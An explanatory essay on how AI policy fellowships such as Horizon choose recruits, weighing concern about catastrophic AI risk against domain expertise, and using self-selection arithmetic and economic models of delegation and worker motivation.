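# Choosing recruits for AI policy work: shared views on catastrophic risk or domain expertise

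## Two ways of choosing people for AI policy work

AI policy is the set of laws, rules and government decisions that shape how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. Foundations, training programmes and research institutes bring many new people into this work, especially in Washington, and those involved disagree about whom to recruit. Some favour people who already think AI could cause a catastrophe, because they expect them to stay with the problem when public attention moves elsewhere. Others favour people who know law, defence, computing or how a government department works, whatever they think about catastrophe. They argue that officials will trust these recruits, and that a field of like-minded people makes mistakes that nobody in it notices.

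Suppose a foundation has money for twenty policy fellows, who will each spend a year in a government office or a think tank (a research institute that advises policymakers). The Horizon Fellowship, a similar programme in Washington, offers its mid-level fellows for 2027 about $150,000 a year in salary, benefits and training money, according to the call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). At that rate, twenty fellows would cost about $3 million. Suppose five applicants know a field thoroughly and have also worried about AI for years, so the foundation readily accepts them. For the other fifteen places, it must choose between graduates who have read deeply about AI risk but never worked in an office, and lawyers or engineers with a decade of experience who think talk of extinction is overblown.

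### Who supplies the people

A placement fellowship, usually funded by donors, puts a person to work in a government office or think tank for a year or two. Courses and shorter programmes also supply people to the same offices. In a notice on early-career support, Horizon lists both final-year undergraduates and experienced policy professionals newly interested in AI as suitable applicants (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator*, 2026). Stanford's institute for human-centred AI sends students to Washington for the summer (Stanford HAI, *Tech Ethics & Policy*, 2024). Think tanks also recruit their own fellows. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a Marine Corps pilot and a professor of public administration among them.

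Governments rely on these programmes because they have few technical staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said that companies cannot be left to govern important technologies alone, and that government struggles to do its part because it lacks talent and independent expertise. He attributed this partly to pay but more to culture, since engineers and government hiring managers seldom meet and do not speak the same language. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that both supporters and opponents of donor-funded staffing traced its growth to Washington's shortage of people who understand technology. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government, so a funder that picks twenty fellows is probably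 also picking a good number of later officials.

Much of the money for work on AI risk came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, for causes ranging from malaria vaccines to housing reform, and that it had funded AI safety since 2015. Other donors also gave more than $100 million through it in 2024.

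Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can using evidence and reasoning. Many of them work on global poverty or animal welfare, while others treat preventing an AI catastrophe as a leading priority. Some of the latter are longtermists, who hold that we should give heavy weight to how our choices affect people in the far future. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grants on AI governance, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that longtermism motivated its AI funding, though he was giving his own views and not the foundation's.

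### Four kinds of applicant

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. A risk-concerned recruit is someone who believed before being recruited that this risk is serious and should be a policy priority. A domain expert is someone recruited for their knowledge of a subject, such as law or biology, or of how government works, whatever their view of the risk. A person can fit both definitions or neither.

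| | Has relevant expertise | Has little expertise yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Already concerned about catastrophic AI risk** | A virologist who fears that AI will help someone build a pandemic weapon | A philosophy graduate who ran a student group on AI risk |
| **Not concerned** | A procurement lawyer who thinks that bad contracts are the main problem with AI in government | A capable generalist who finds technology interesting |

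Everybody wants to hire the virologist. The generalist is a reasonable candidate for a junior post, but few people would rank them above the others. People disagree about the philosophy graduate and the lawyer, since choosing either means giving up domain expertise or shared views on catastrophic risk. The table also describes people only as they are when they apply. The graduate may later learn procurement law, and the lawyer may come to worry about catastrophic risk.

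How often the two approaches conflict depends on how many people have both the shared views and the expertise. Muehlhauser listed the scarcity of such people as the first of three bottlenecks in his grantmaking. Very few people sympathised with longtermism, he wrote, and fewer still had the skills and experience for AI governance. He estimated that "a few thousand" people would call themselves primarily longtermist. He based this on a survey in which 40% of effective altruists named the long-term future as their top cause, and on a count of about 6,500 active effective altruists, which gives about 2,600 people. He compared this with the 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States.

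That figure undercounts people concerned about AI risk, perhaps by a lot, because a person can fear an AI catastrophe for the sake of people alive today and hold no view about the far future. The figure also predates ChatGPT, which was released in 2022 and made AI a subject of general conversation. The pool of concerned experts must be larger now, but nobody in these debates has established how much larger.

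### Belief, preference and membership

Disputes about recruitment tend to conflate beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is, policy preferences, and membership. A policy preference might be that governments should license the developers of advanced models. Membership means belonging to EA, drawing a salary from Open Philanthropy's money, or moving among people who do. The phrase "mission alignment", meaning agreement between a recruit's goals and those of the organisation or funder recruiting them, can cover any of these, so it is a poor guide to what a programme's organisers want.

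People who believe AI poses a catastrophic risk disagree about policy. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other veterans of longtermist AI governance and found very little consensus among them, including on whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. People can also support the same policy without sharing that belief. The Washington Examiner's critical report on Horizon, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, noted that national security hawks and effective altruists both tend to support controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

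Membership is also a weak sign of belief, if the foundation's staff are right. Muehlhauser wrote, without giving a count, that the vast majority of his AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. Money can still influence what people say without changing what they think, because a fellow who hopes for another grant has a reason to be tactful.

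The critics whom Politico quoted in 2023 were arguing about different items on this list. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, questioned the belief, asking how likely the predicted disasters were and on what grounds. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, criticized the preference for licensing, which she expected to entrench the largest companies. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, was concerned with membership and called for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Horizon replied that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. If that is true, it partly answers a complaint about uniform beliefs, but it does not answer Skaggs, who could accept it and still want the donors disclosed.

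Muehlhauser's own argument is about outlook, by which he means a belief about the danger and a moral view of how much it matters. He does not ask for people who agree on policy.

### The case for people who are already concerned

The argument for choosing people who share a concern about catastrophic risk rests on uncertainty about which policies would help. Muehlhauser reported that his foundation did not know which "intermediate goals" (such as a particular law or safety standard) would improve the odds of a good outcome, or even which would do more good than harm. If it knew, he wrote, it could fund anyone who pursued the right goals well, "whether they are sympathetic to longtermism or not". Without that knowledge, someone has to work out the goals, and he found it hard to hand that task to people who did not share the longtermist outlook. In a minority of cases, this was because the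 research was too sensitive to describe. More often, it was because people approach a question differently when they care about different outcomes. An economist who studies AI and employment will do good work on that subject but may never reach the question the funder needed answered.

Timing also supports choosing people for their views on catastrophic risk. Muehlhauser expected the most important decisions to fall in an "AI crunch time" lasting between one and twenty years, and guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Since nobody could yet say what to push for, he advised longtermists to spend years earning credibility in relevant jobs while they kept thinking about the problem, so they would be ready to act once the right course became clearer. That plan needs people who will still care about catastrophe after a decade of ordinary government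 work. A contract cannot guarantee this, so a funder might reasonably look for people who cared before they were paid to work on it.

The rule that fellows should share a concern about catastrophic risk is an inference from the reasons Muehlhauser gave in his career advice, and he did not propose it himself. Those reasons are strongest when the job is to decide what goals to pursue. If a funder already knows that it wants, for example, better security at AI companies, a computer security specialist who has never thought about extinction may serve it perfectly well. By Muehlhauser's reasoning, someone who believes in the risk but thinks the goals are now reasonably clear should care less about finding other believers.

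### The case for expertise and differing views

Zwetsloot argued the other position from the perspective of the offices that receive fellows. In his view, government needs people who can answer its questions about technology, and the office, not the programme, should choose the questions. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions, refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and looks for fellows who are humble and "bring a variety of perspectives". Open Philanthropy, which incubated the fellowship, used similar language in a 2022 document that Politico found, saying that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. The same document said that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, so it had both aims from early on.

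These are statements of policy, and an organisation facing criticism has every reason to make them. Allan Dafoe, who shares Muehlhauser's concern with the long term, made a fuller argument for breadth in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He pointed out that AI might cause disaster in several ways. One is a single system far more intelligent than any human, but more mundane advances in sensors and cyberweapons could also destabilise nuclear deterrence. Understanding how requires knowledge of nuclear command and control, undersea detection and the fear of a first strike, which people do not gain by being concerned about AI. Dafoe wanted the field to be "a metropolis", densely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated island.

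Dafoe's historical example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others foresee an arms race, but the outcome depended on technical detail, Soviet-American bargaining and a handful of individuals. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly derailed it, and Bernard Baruch, who had to present it, distorted it. Dafoe concluded that a field should have experts on many subjects who are ready to adapt what they know and are trusted by whoever holds power. He still thought motivation was necessary, and he counted "well-motivated and competent advisors" among the things that research should produce.

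Dafoe also said when his advice would fail. The more someone expects a machine to gain a decisive advantage soon by improving itself, the more sense it makes to concentrate on cutting-edge AI and the few groups likely to build such a machine. A funder who expects this has less use for a nuclear strategist. The choice between the philosophy graduate and the lawyer therefore depends partly on a forecast about AI, and the people choosing disagree about that forecast.

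Another argument for breadth is that a funder may be wrong about the risk itself. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest, with prizes of $25,000 to $75,000, for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe was (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, later told a reader that the foundation's staff had no single view of such questions, that the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, and that the judges had not moved very far. Advocates of mixed recruitment would have the funder hire some people who think the danger is small, because a colleague who has to put their name to the same memo is harder to ignore than a contest that has ended.

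## How a recruitment programme selects for views on risk, with or without a screen

Screening means accepting or rejecting applicants by a test, whether or not the programme states it. Self-selection is the effect of who chooses to apply, and it can leave a programme with applicants of only one view before anyone reviews an application. A foundation that wants sceptics among its fellows therefore has to do more than leave questions about catastrophic risk off the application form. Outsiders struggle to tell screening from self-selection because they see only the final list of names.

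The Horizon Fellowship is a good example because Horizon publishes its selection stages and critics have disputed how it chooses fellows. It closed applications for its 2027 cohort on 30 August 2026 and plans to make most offers by the end of November, according to the call that Binghamton University reposted. Suppose the applicants include the procurement lawyer who worries about bad contracts and not about catastrophe, now ten years into her career, and her twin, who has the same career but fears that AI will cause a catastrophe. Any difference in how the two fare comes from their views.

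### From the advert to the application

The lawyer first has to hear about the fellowship. University career offices post Horizon's adverts. Rutgers University posted the 2027 call, as did Binghamton, and the La Follette School of Public Affairs posted one for Horizon's Career Accelerator, a nine-month online programme of mentoring and training for people who want AI policy jobs. Websites for people who worry about catastrophic risk post them too. Effective altruism's main website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". *Applications are now open for the 2025 Horizon Fellowship cohort* appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose members have debated AI catastrophe for years. Before Horizon became a separate organisation, Open Philanthropy ran the fellowship and announced its first two rounds on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

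The lawyer left university a decade ago and reads none of these. Her twin quite possibly reads one of them.

Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that its staff also gave as many campus talks as they could, coached people one to one, and ran a weekend on biosecurity careers with Brown University's Pandemic Center. He thought this had reached a few hundred people in about a year. Horizon does not report in its calls how many applicants came by each route, so a listing on LessWrong shows only that the site's readers had a chance to apply.

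Pay affects who applies. For 2027, Horizon offers base salaries of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and $190,000 or more to senior fellows. Fellows typically have at least three years' experience, and senior fellows typically have twelve. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he had to select people willing to live on public-sector salaries in the long run, and that paying too much would attract people who would not stay. That makes sense if the aim is to supply permanent officials. But a lawyer who fears for humanity's survival has more reason to accept a pay cut than one who wants better contracts, so modest pay probably raises the share of applicants who are concerned about catastrophe.

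Horizon, by contrast, has made changes that should draw in more domain experts, whatever they think about extinction. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* lists a middle salary of $105,000 for the 2023 cohort. The figure rose to $113,000 for 2026, and for 2027 it is 24% above the 2023 level, though some of that increase only keeps up with prices. Horizon added a senior level this year. It has also opened a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

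The lawyer may still decide that the fellowship is not for her. Horizon does not require policy experience, but it says that competitive candidates have usually shown expertise in their area of technology, through coursework, work, research, policy writing or "deep self-study". Counting self-study helps people without credentials, and also people who have spent years reading about AI because it frightens them. The lawyer knows a lot about how agencies buy software but may not consider that expertise in AI. Horizon warns in its call that good candidates often rule themselves out too quickly, and her twin, if she has friends who were fellows, has already heard this from them.

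### From the written questions to the offer

Horizon selects applicants through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Its call for 2027 does not include the questions. For the Career Accelerator, Horizon asks for short answers about the applicant's motivations and experiences, of up to 200 words each. In 2021, when the fellowship still belonged to Open Philanthropy, applicants had to submit a personal statement, a short essay and a separate statement of motivation. In the statement of motivation, they had to explain how their interests and plans aligned with the foundation's goals on the societal impacts of technology. A year later, the application form had a set of short questions about motivations and experiences instead.

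A question about motivation can draw out applicants' views on catastrophe without mentioning it. The lawyer would write that agencies waste money on systems they do not understand. Her twin would write that there may be only a few years left to prevent a disaster. A reviewer who shares that fear may think the twin more driven, while a retired Pentagon official might think her overly emotional. The effect depends on who reads the answers. Open Philanthropy told applicants that outside advisers would help evaluate them, but did not name the advisers.

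Interviews leave reviewers more room for judgement. In the announcements of its first two rounds, Open Philanthropy said it expected to weigh "fit" and soft skills more heavily than knowledge, because a programme can teach people how Congress works but can hardly change their personality. Fit included being comfortable working with people one disagrees with, a criterion that should count against zealots. But fit is vague, and interviewers may see more of it in people who talk the way they do.

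The work test leaves the least room for applicants' views to affect selection, because a grader can mark a memo without knowing who wrote it. Its topic could still favour one twin over the other. A task about controls on dangerous models, unlike one about a software contract, would suit the twin who has followed that debate. Because Horizon pays applicants for the test, a busy lawyer with a mild interest has less reason to drop out.

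Reference checks are a recent addition to Horizon's published list of selection steps. For the 2026 cohort, PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a repost of the advert on a jobs site, listed only written questions, interviews and work tests. A reference counts for more when the reviewer knows the referee. If Horizon's reviewers come largely from the circles where people discuss AI catastrophe, an applicant with referees from those circles has an advantage over an otherwise identical one without them. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both had ties to effective altruism through earlier jobs at a Georgetown think tank. Those ties are some evidence of whom they know, but very little evidence of how they score applications.

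### From training to a government office

Successful applicants train part-time and remotely from January to March 2027, then spend a weekend together in Washington. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. Horizon says it stays neutral on policy, but the other fellows could still affect the lawyer's views. If most of her cohort worry about catastrophe, she will often hear good arguments for that concern. Horizon also offers her a continuing community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. She might change her mind or learn to keep her views to herself. Horizon has not reported how fellows' views change over the programme.

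In April and May, fellows choose which host offices to pursue, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. This is the only stage at which someone outside the programme decides on an applicant, and an office that thinks talk of extinction is fantasy can turn the twin away.

Almost every fellow eventually finds an office, however. Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100%, and most fellows get several offers. All 15 finalists in the first cohort found a place, although Open Philanthropy's rules would have dropped anyone who failed to find one in time. Open Philanthropy had expected this from the record of older programmes. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, received seven offers for each fellow in 2020, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional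 fellows in 2019. With demand this high, offices' preferences affect where fellows go, but the cohort's composition depends mostly on the programme's earlier choices and those of the applicants.

Seniority also affects placement. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so a student who found the fellowship through a campus group on AI risk will start at one, not in a federal agency. Five members of the first cohort went to government offices and ten to think tanks and other nonprofits, according to Open Philanthropy's grant record (2022). The foundation set aside $2,869,940 for that cohort, or about $191,000 a fellow, including running costs and grants to some hosts. The host directs a fellow's work, and Horizon influences the advice the host receives mainly through its choice of whom to send.

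By Horizon's count, over 90% of fellows then stay in policy. When Horizon had made a little over 50 placements, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, found that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, still thought it too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers. That caution is right, because Horizon picks people who want public-service careers, and many of them would have found one anyway.

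Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that two-thirds of TechCongress graduates move into public service and nonprofits. This is lower than Horizon's figure, but TechCongress recruits people who can return to well-paid technology jobs. Horizon does not break its figure down by what fellows believed when they applied, so the figure does not show whether the twin would stay longer than the lawyer.

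### The dispute over screening

Horizon denied in October 2023 that it screens for belief in long-term AI risk, and Open Philanthropy made the same denial about itself. Politico's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* set both denials beside an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document. According to that document, the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but it did not expect them to hold a particular worldview. By the time the article appeared, the passage was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page.

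This is weak evidence of a screen. A programme that "would consider" people with a certain interest has not said that it prefers them, and the rest of the passage suggests there is no screen.

The announcements on the EA Forum are stronger evidence. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021) listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" as the first criterion apart from the right level of seniority, ahead of fit for policy work and some relevant expertise. *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022) still put alignment first, but dropped the longtermist wording and described the priorities as those "in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". Both announcements explained at some length what the programme meant by fit and expertise, but not how reviewers would judge alignment.

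Open Philanthropy described the fellowship differently on its own website, where it listed professional experience, expertise and communication skills for each track and did not mention alignment. It said the programme was for people with an interest in, experience with, or expertise relevant to the long-term effects of these technologies, so on that wording expertise alone would do. The lawyer would have thought herself eligible if she had read the website, but might reasonably have concluded from the forum that the foundation wanted someone else. Even if reviewers had scored all applicants in the same way, the forum wording would have given people like her less encouragement to apply.

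A criterion that requires "sufficient" alignment is a screen of some kind, but whether it tested belief in catastrophe depends on how reviewers applied it. They may have passed anyone who wanted to work on AI or biosecurity, much as a cancer charity expects its fellows to care about cancer. The 2021 wording is harder to interpret this way, because longtermism is a moral view that most biosecurity specialists do not hold. But both announcements also stated a wish for "translators" who could move between effective altruists and everyone else, and a cohort made up only of believers would have been poorly suited to that role. Politico did not report a case of reviewers rejecting someone for doubting the risk.

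Only two cohorts had started work when Horizon issued its denial, and both had applied under announcements that listed alignment first. The denial is hard to reconcile with those published criteria if it was meant to cover the fellows then in Congress, but it may well be accurate if it described Horizon's practice since becoming independent. Horizon's call for 2027 contains no such criterion. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, added that the foundation had played no active role in screening even while Horizon's founders worked as its consultants, but it remains unclear how the consultants applied the criterion.

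### Self-selection in invented numbers

Even if reviewers ignore applicants' views on risk, most applicants may still be concerned about catastrophe, though nobody knows the actual numbers.

Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for a fellowship and 100 of them are concerned about catastrophic risk. Those 100 see the advert more often and care more about the subject, so 20% of them apply, compared with 2% of the other 900. Reviewers score applicants on "motivation", without asking about catastrophic risk, and accept 30% of the concerned applicants and 15% of the rest.

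| | Concerned | Not concerned | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Applicants | 20 | 18 | 53% |
| Accepted | 6 | 2.7 | 69% |

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Among qualified people, the odds that someone is concerned are 1 to 9. Concerned people are ten times as likely to apply, so the odds among applicants are 10 to 9. Reviewers are twice as likely to accept them, so the odds among those accepted are 20 to 9, or 69%. Most of the change happens before review, so a critic who found that 69% of a cohort was concerned might wrongly attribute the whole increase to the reviewers.

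The result depends heavily on the first factor. If concerned people were three times as likely to apply, instead of ten, they would make up 25% of applicants and 40% of those accepted. Horizon could estimate this factor by asking applicants about their views and surveying a sample of qualified people who had not applied. The 10% starting share is just as uncertain, because it depends on who counts as qualified. Including every procurement lawyer in the country would push it close to zero.

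### What would show who the fellows are

Anonymous surveys would give the clearest answer. Before any decisions are made, an outside body could ask every applicant how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how they rank it against other problems with AI, and where they heard of the fellowship. It could then report the answers separately for all applicants, those interviewed and those offered places. Comparing the groups would show how much of the final mix of views came from who applied and how much from whom the reviewers chose. Asking the fellows again when they finish would show whether the programme changes people's minds.

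In such a survey, applicants may give the answers they think the programme wants, even if it firmly promises anonymity. In a cohort of 15, a breakdown by view and host office could identify individuals, so the surveyors would have to pool responses from several years.

Neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published anything of this kind. Open Philanthropy released the names and hosts of its first fellows, and Horizon publishes profiles, placements and accomplishments. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That is some evidence of political balance, but little evidence of the fellows' views on catastrophic risk, because both parties include people who are worried about it and people who are not.

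The remaining evidence is testimony. A person close to Horizon who had socialised with fellows told the Examiner that their views on effective altruism and export controls varied widely and that some were sceptical. The Examiner also noted that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who criticised licensing, told Politico that the network Open Philanthropy funds was "so homogenous in their ideology", though she was describing the whole network and not Horizon's cohorts. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In a cohort of 29 with the invented odds, 20 fellows would be concerned and nine would not, so a reporter could easily find several sceptics to quote even if a critic could say with some justification that one outlook prevailed.

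### What view-blind selection can correct

View-blind selection means reviewers decide without knowing what an applicant thinks about catastrophic risk. A programme could drop the motivation question, remove the names of employers and student groups from CVs, and have graders mark the work test before anyone reads the rest of the application. In the invented example, this would eliminate the reviewers' two-to-one preference and lower the share of concerned fellows from 69% to 53%.

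Blind selection would probably achieve somewhat less in practice. Interviewers cannot avoid learning what applicants think, and referees may mention it. Removing the name of a student group on AI risk from an application can also remove the only evidence that a graduate has run anything. People who think that concern about catastrophe keeps staff working on the problem would lose the information they most want.

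Blind review does not change who applies. To do that, the programme would have to raise its pay again or reach other people, for instance through bar associations, engineering societies and newsletters for federal contracting staff. If 4% of the unconcerned applied instead of 2%, there would be 36 unconcerned applicants and 20 concerned ones, and the concerned share would drop from 53% to 36%. In this example, doubling applications from the unconcerned has exactly the same effect on the final cohort as removing the reviewers' preference. A programme that did both would accept a cohort that was about a third concerned.

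Not asking applicants about their views on risk also makes it harder for a programme to know whether it has the range of views it values. Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum". If it never asks them, it can know this only from reading what they publish and talking to them, and fellows who disagree with their colleagues may say the least. Horizon could instead survey fellows anonymously after making its offers, when the answers can no longer affect anyone's place, and use the results to decide where to advertise the following year.

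## What shared views about risk add: motivation, effort and trust

Some funders care about applicants' views on catastrophic risk because they will see very little of what fellows do after the fellowship. The procurement lawyer and her twin may each work in government for another thirty years after the one the foundation paid for.

### Work that nobody checks

Suppose the foundation places the twin in a Senate office. It hopes for a decade or more of useful work from her, but its grant covers one year, and even in that year she answers to the senator. A contract would not help much, because nobody can specify in advance what useful work on AI risk will be. It might mean noticing that a clause in a defence bill exempts the most dangerous models from testing, or telling the senator that a popular proposal would achieve nothing. If she missed the clause, nobody would know.

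Money does not solve the problem, because the Senate cannot pay a recruit for each clause she reads, and a technology company will probably offer her more whenever she wants to leave. The foundation therefore looks for someone who would read the bill closely without supervision or a bonus, and a person who fears for humanity's survival seems likely to do so.

But the lawyer would also work hard without a supervisor. She has already spent ten years on bad contracts for modest pay. She might read the same defence bill late into the night and find faults in its purchasing rules. The twin's concern gives the foundation some assurance about which problems the twin will look for, which matters most when she can choose her own work.

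*Field-Building and Deep Models*, an online dialogue between two invented characters, applies a similar argument to an organisation's own staff. Ben wants colleagues who share "deep models" of AI risk, meaning a detailed understanding that takes many steps of reasoning to build. He cites the start-up investor Y Combinator's view that the first ten to twenty hires determine whether a company succeeds or fails. He argues that a founder bases thousands of decisions on such an understanding, so co-founders must share at least 90% of it. He thinks the need for shared models depends on how much of an organisation's work is new, so a corner shop, where the work is familiar, can manage without them.

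Albert, the other character, asks whether a web designer or an office manager really needs to share anyone's feelings about the fate of humanity. Ben thinks they often do. He says Open Philanthropy could not have used a typical hiring manager in its early days because it looked for unusual qualities, such as how easily someone could explain how strongly they held a belief and why. Albert replies that able outsiders, such as the AI researcher Stuart Russell, can make many of the key inferences themselves if given money and support. According to a note at the end, most of the dialogue's proofreaders had substantial disagreements with it.

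By Ben's standard, only some of a policy fellow's work calls for shared models. Preparing a senator for a hearing is familiar work that the lawyer could learn quickly. Drafting the first federal test of whether an AI model can help someone build a pathogen is new, and a person who had never thought about the danger might test for the wrong thing. But Ben wants colleagues to share an understanding, and someone can understand the whole argument for catastrophe and still reject its conclusion. He says that researchers at MIRI, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI safe, especially want people who understand their models and disagree. A funder who applied this standard would ask applicants to explain the argument for catastrophic risk, and the lawyer could probably do that after a month of reading.

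Shared views might also protect an organisation from drifting away from its purpose. One recruit who does not share the founders' aim makes little difference, but recruits gain seniority and hire others. Suppose everyone at a new think tank is concerned about catastrophic risk, but a fifth of the staff are replaced each year and only half of the newcomers are concerned. The share of concerned staff falls to 90% after one year, 76% after three and 66% after five, without anyone having decided on the change. Founders who are sure of their cause will see this as a loss, while a donor who thinks the founders may have exaggerated the danger might welcome it.

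### Delegating to an ally

Political scientists have studied a similar problem, in which a legislature leaves decisions to officials it cannot watch closely. *Theories of Delegation* (Hammond, Glazer and Bendor, 2001) surveys this work and discusses the "ally principle", the rule that a boss should delegate to people whose goals are similar to her own.

For example, suppose a senator wants a policy to end up at 0 on some scale. The result depends on what an official chooses and on a shock of plus or minus 10 that only an expert can foresee. An expert who shares the senator's goal offsets the shock and delivers 0, while an expert who would prefer 4 delivers 4. Since both know the same things, the senator should choose the one who shares her goal. A novice who shares her goal can't foresee the shock, so he chooses 0 and the result lands 10 away from what they both want. The senator would do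 better with an expert who disagrees with her than with this novice, as long as the disagreement is less than 10.

The example simplifies a model from *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007), built to explain why governments have expert officials. It applies to the philosophy graduate and the lawyer because they know different things. If the funder is mainly unsure how a rule will work inside an agency, only the lawyer can foresee the shock. If the funder is mainly unsure whether licensing AI developers would make a catastrophe less likely, neither can foresee it, and the graduate has the advantage of wanting what the funder wants.

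The ally principle also depends on details of the models. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, complained that few researchers had gone beyond a core set of standard assumptions. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, changed one by limiting the number of possible conditions the world could be in. In their model, moving slightly closer to the boss's views did not make a moderately biased official a better choice, and the boss preferred to appoint an amateur. In *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, a later article in *Economics and Politics*, legislators delegate to an institution whose members want different things, and the institution's hierarchy is enough to undercut the principle. A fellow's position is closer to this last case, because her memo goes to a legislative director and then a chief of staff before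 it reaches the senator, and either can rewrite it.

### Motivation in place of a bonus

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models how sharing an employer's mission affects a worker's effort. The employer cannot see how hard the worker tries, but can see whether a project succeeds and pay a bonus if it does. The worker also values success for its own sake, and values it more when the employer has the mission the worker prefers. In the model, effort equals the bonus plus this private value. The employer's best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker, unless the worker has a good offer elsewhere.

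The figures below are invented but follow their formulas. Success is worth 0.5 to the employer, effort is the probability that the project succeeds, and the fixed wage is zero. The good offer elsewhere is worth 0.125 to the worker.

| | Poor match | Good match |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's own value of success | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Bonus, with no good offer elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Effort | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Bonus, with a good offer elsewhere | 0.4 | 0.2 |
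| Effort | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a good outside offer, the well-matched worker tries harder for half the other worker's bonus. When workers have a good outside offer, the employer has to pay enough to keep either one, so both try equally hard and the good match only saves money. Fellows earn a fixed salary. Without a bonus, effort in the model depends only on how much the worker values success, and the well-matched worker tries three times as hard. This is the best theoretical support for the practitioners' argument, although the factor of three comes from the invented numbers.

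Matching staff to a mission also has drawbacks. Besley and Ghatak point out that an employer with devoted staff may turn down a worthwhile change because it would dishearten them. They also expect an organisation to become less productive if it changes its mission in return for a donor's money, since its staff care less about the new mission. They suggest a board of trustees to guard against mission drift, and also mention promoting insiders. A think tank could do both and still hire researchers with a variety of views.

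Besley and Ghatak assumed that employers can see what each worker cares about. Canice Prendergast's *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) drops that assumption. In its model, officials decide whether a client gets something, such as an operation or a tax audit, and they investigate more carefully if they have strong feelings about that client. Patients want an accurate decision about heart surgery, so a doctor who cares about them investigates more thoroughly. Tax cheats benefit from mistakes, so an inspector who is hostile to taxpayers investigates more thoroughly than a kind one. In both cases the government gets more accurate decisions from an official whose feelings differ from its own. By the same reasoning, someone who is afraid of what AI companies are building might make a good inspector of their models.

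This result depends on the 2004 working paper's assumption that an official never recommends anything her own information does not support. Under this assumption, her bias affects how hard she looks for information but never what she reports. Critics of donor-funded fellows would not accept it.

Prendergast also asked who applies when only the applicants know their own feelings. If the pay is too low to attract everyone, the job draws people from both extremes. Those whose feelings best suit the government apply because they will enjoy doing the work well, while those whose feelings suit it least apply because they can frustrate a policy they dislike by doing the work badly. People in the middle stay away. Raising the pay brings them in, but it can also attract people who want only the money, and average effort may fall. This applies only to jobs that involve some discretion and that people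 have strong feelings about. Prendergast thought it more plausible for welfare offices than for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

A government AI office offering modest pay could well fit this description. It would attract some people who are terrified of AI and others who are determined to keep the state from interfering with it. Both groups would write passionate statements of motivation, and reviewers who scored only passion could not tell them apart. A programme that wants commitment to a particular goal therefore has to find out what each applicant is committed to.

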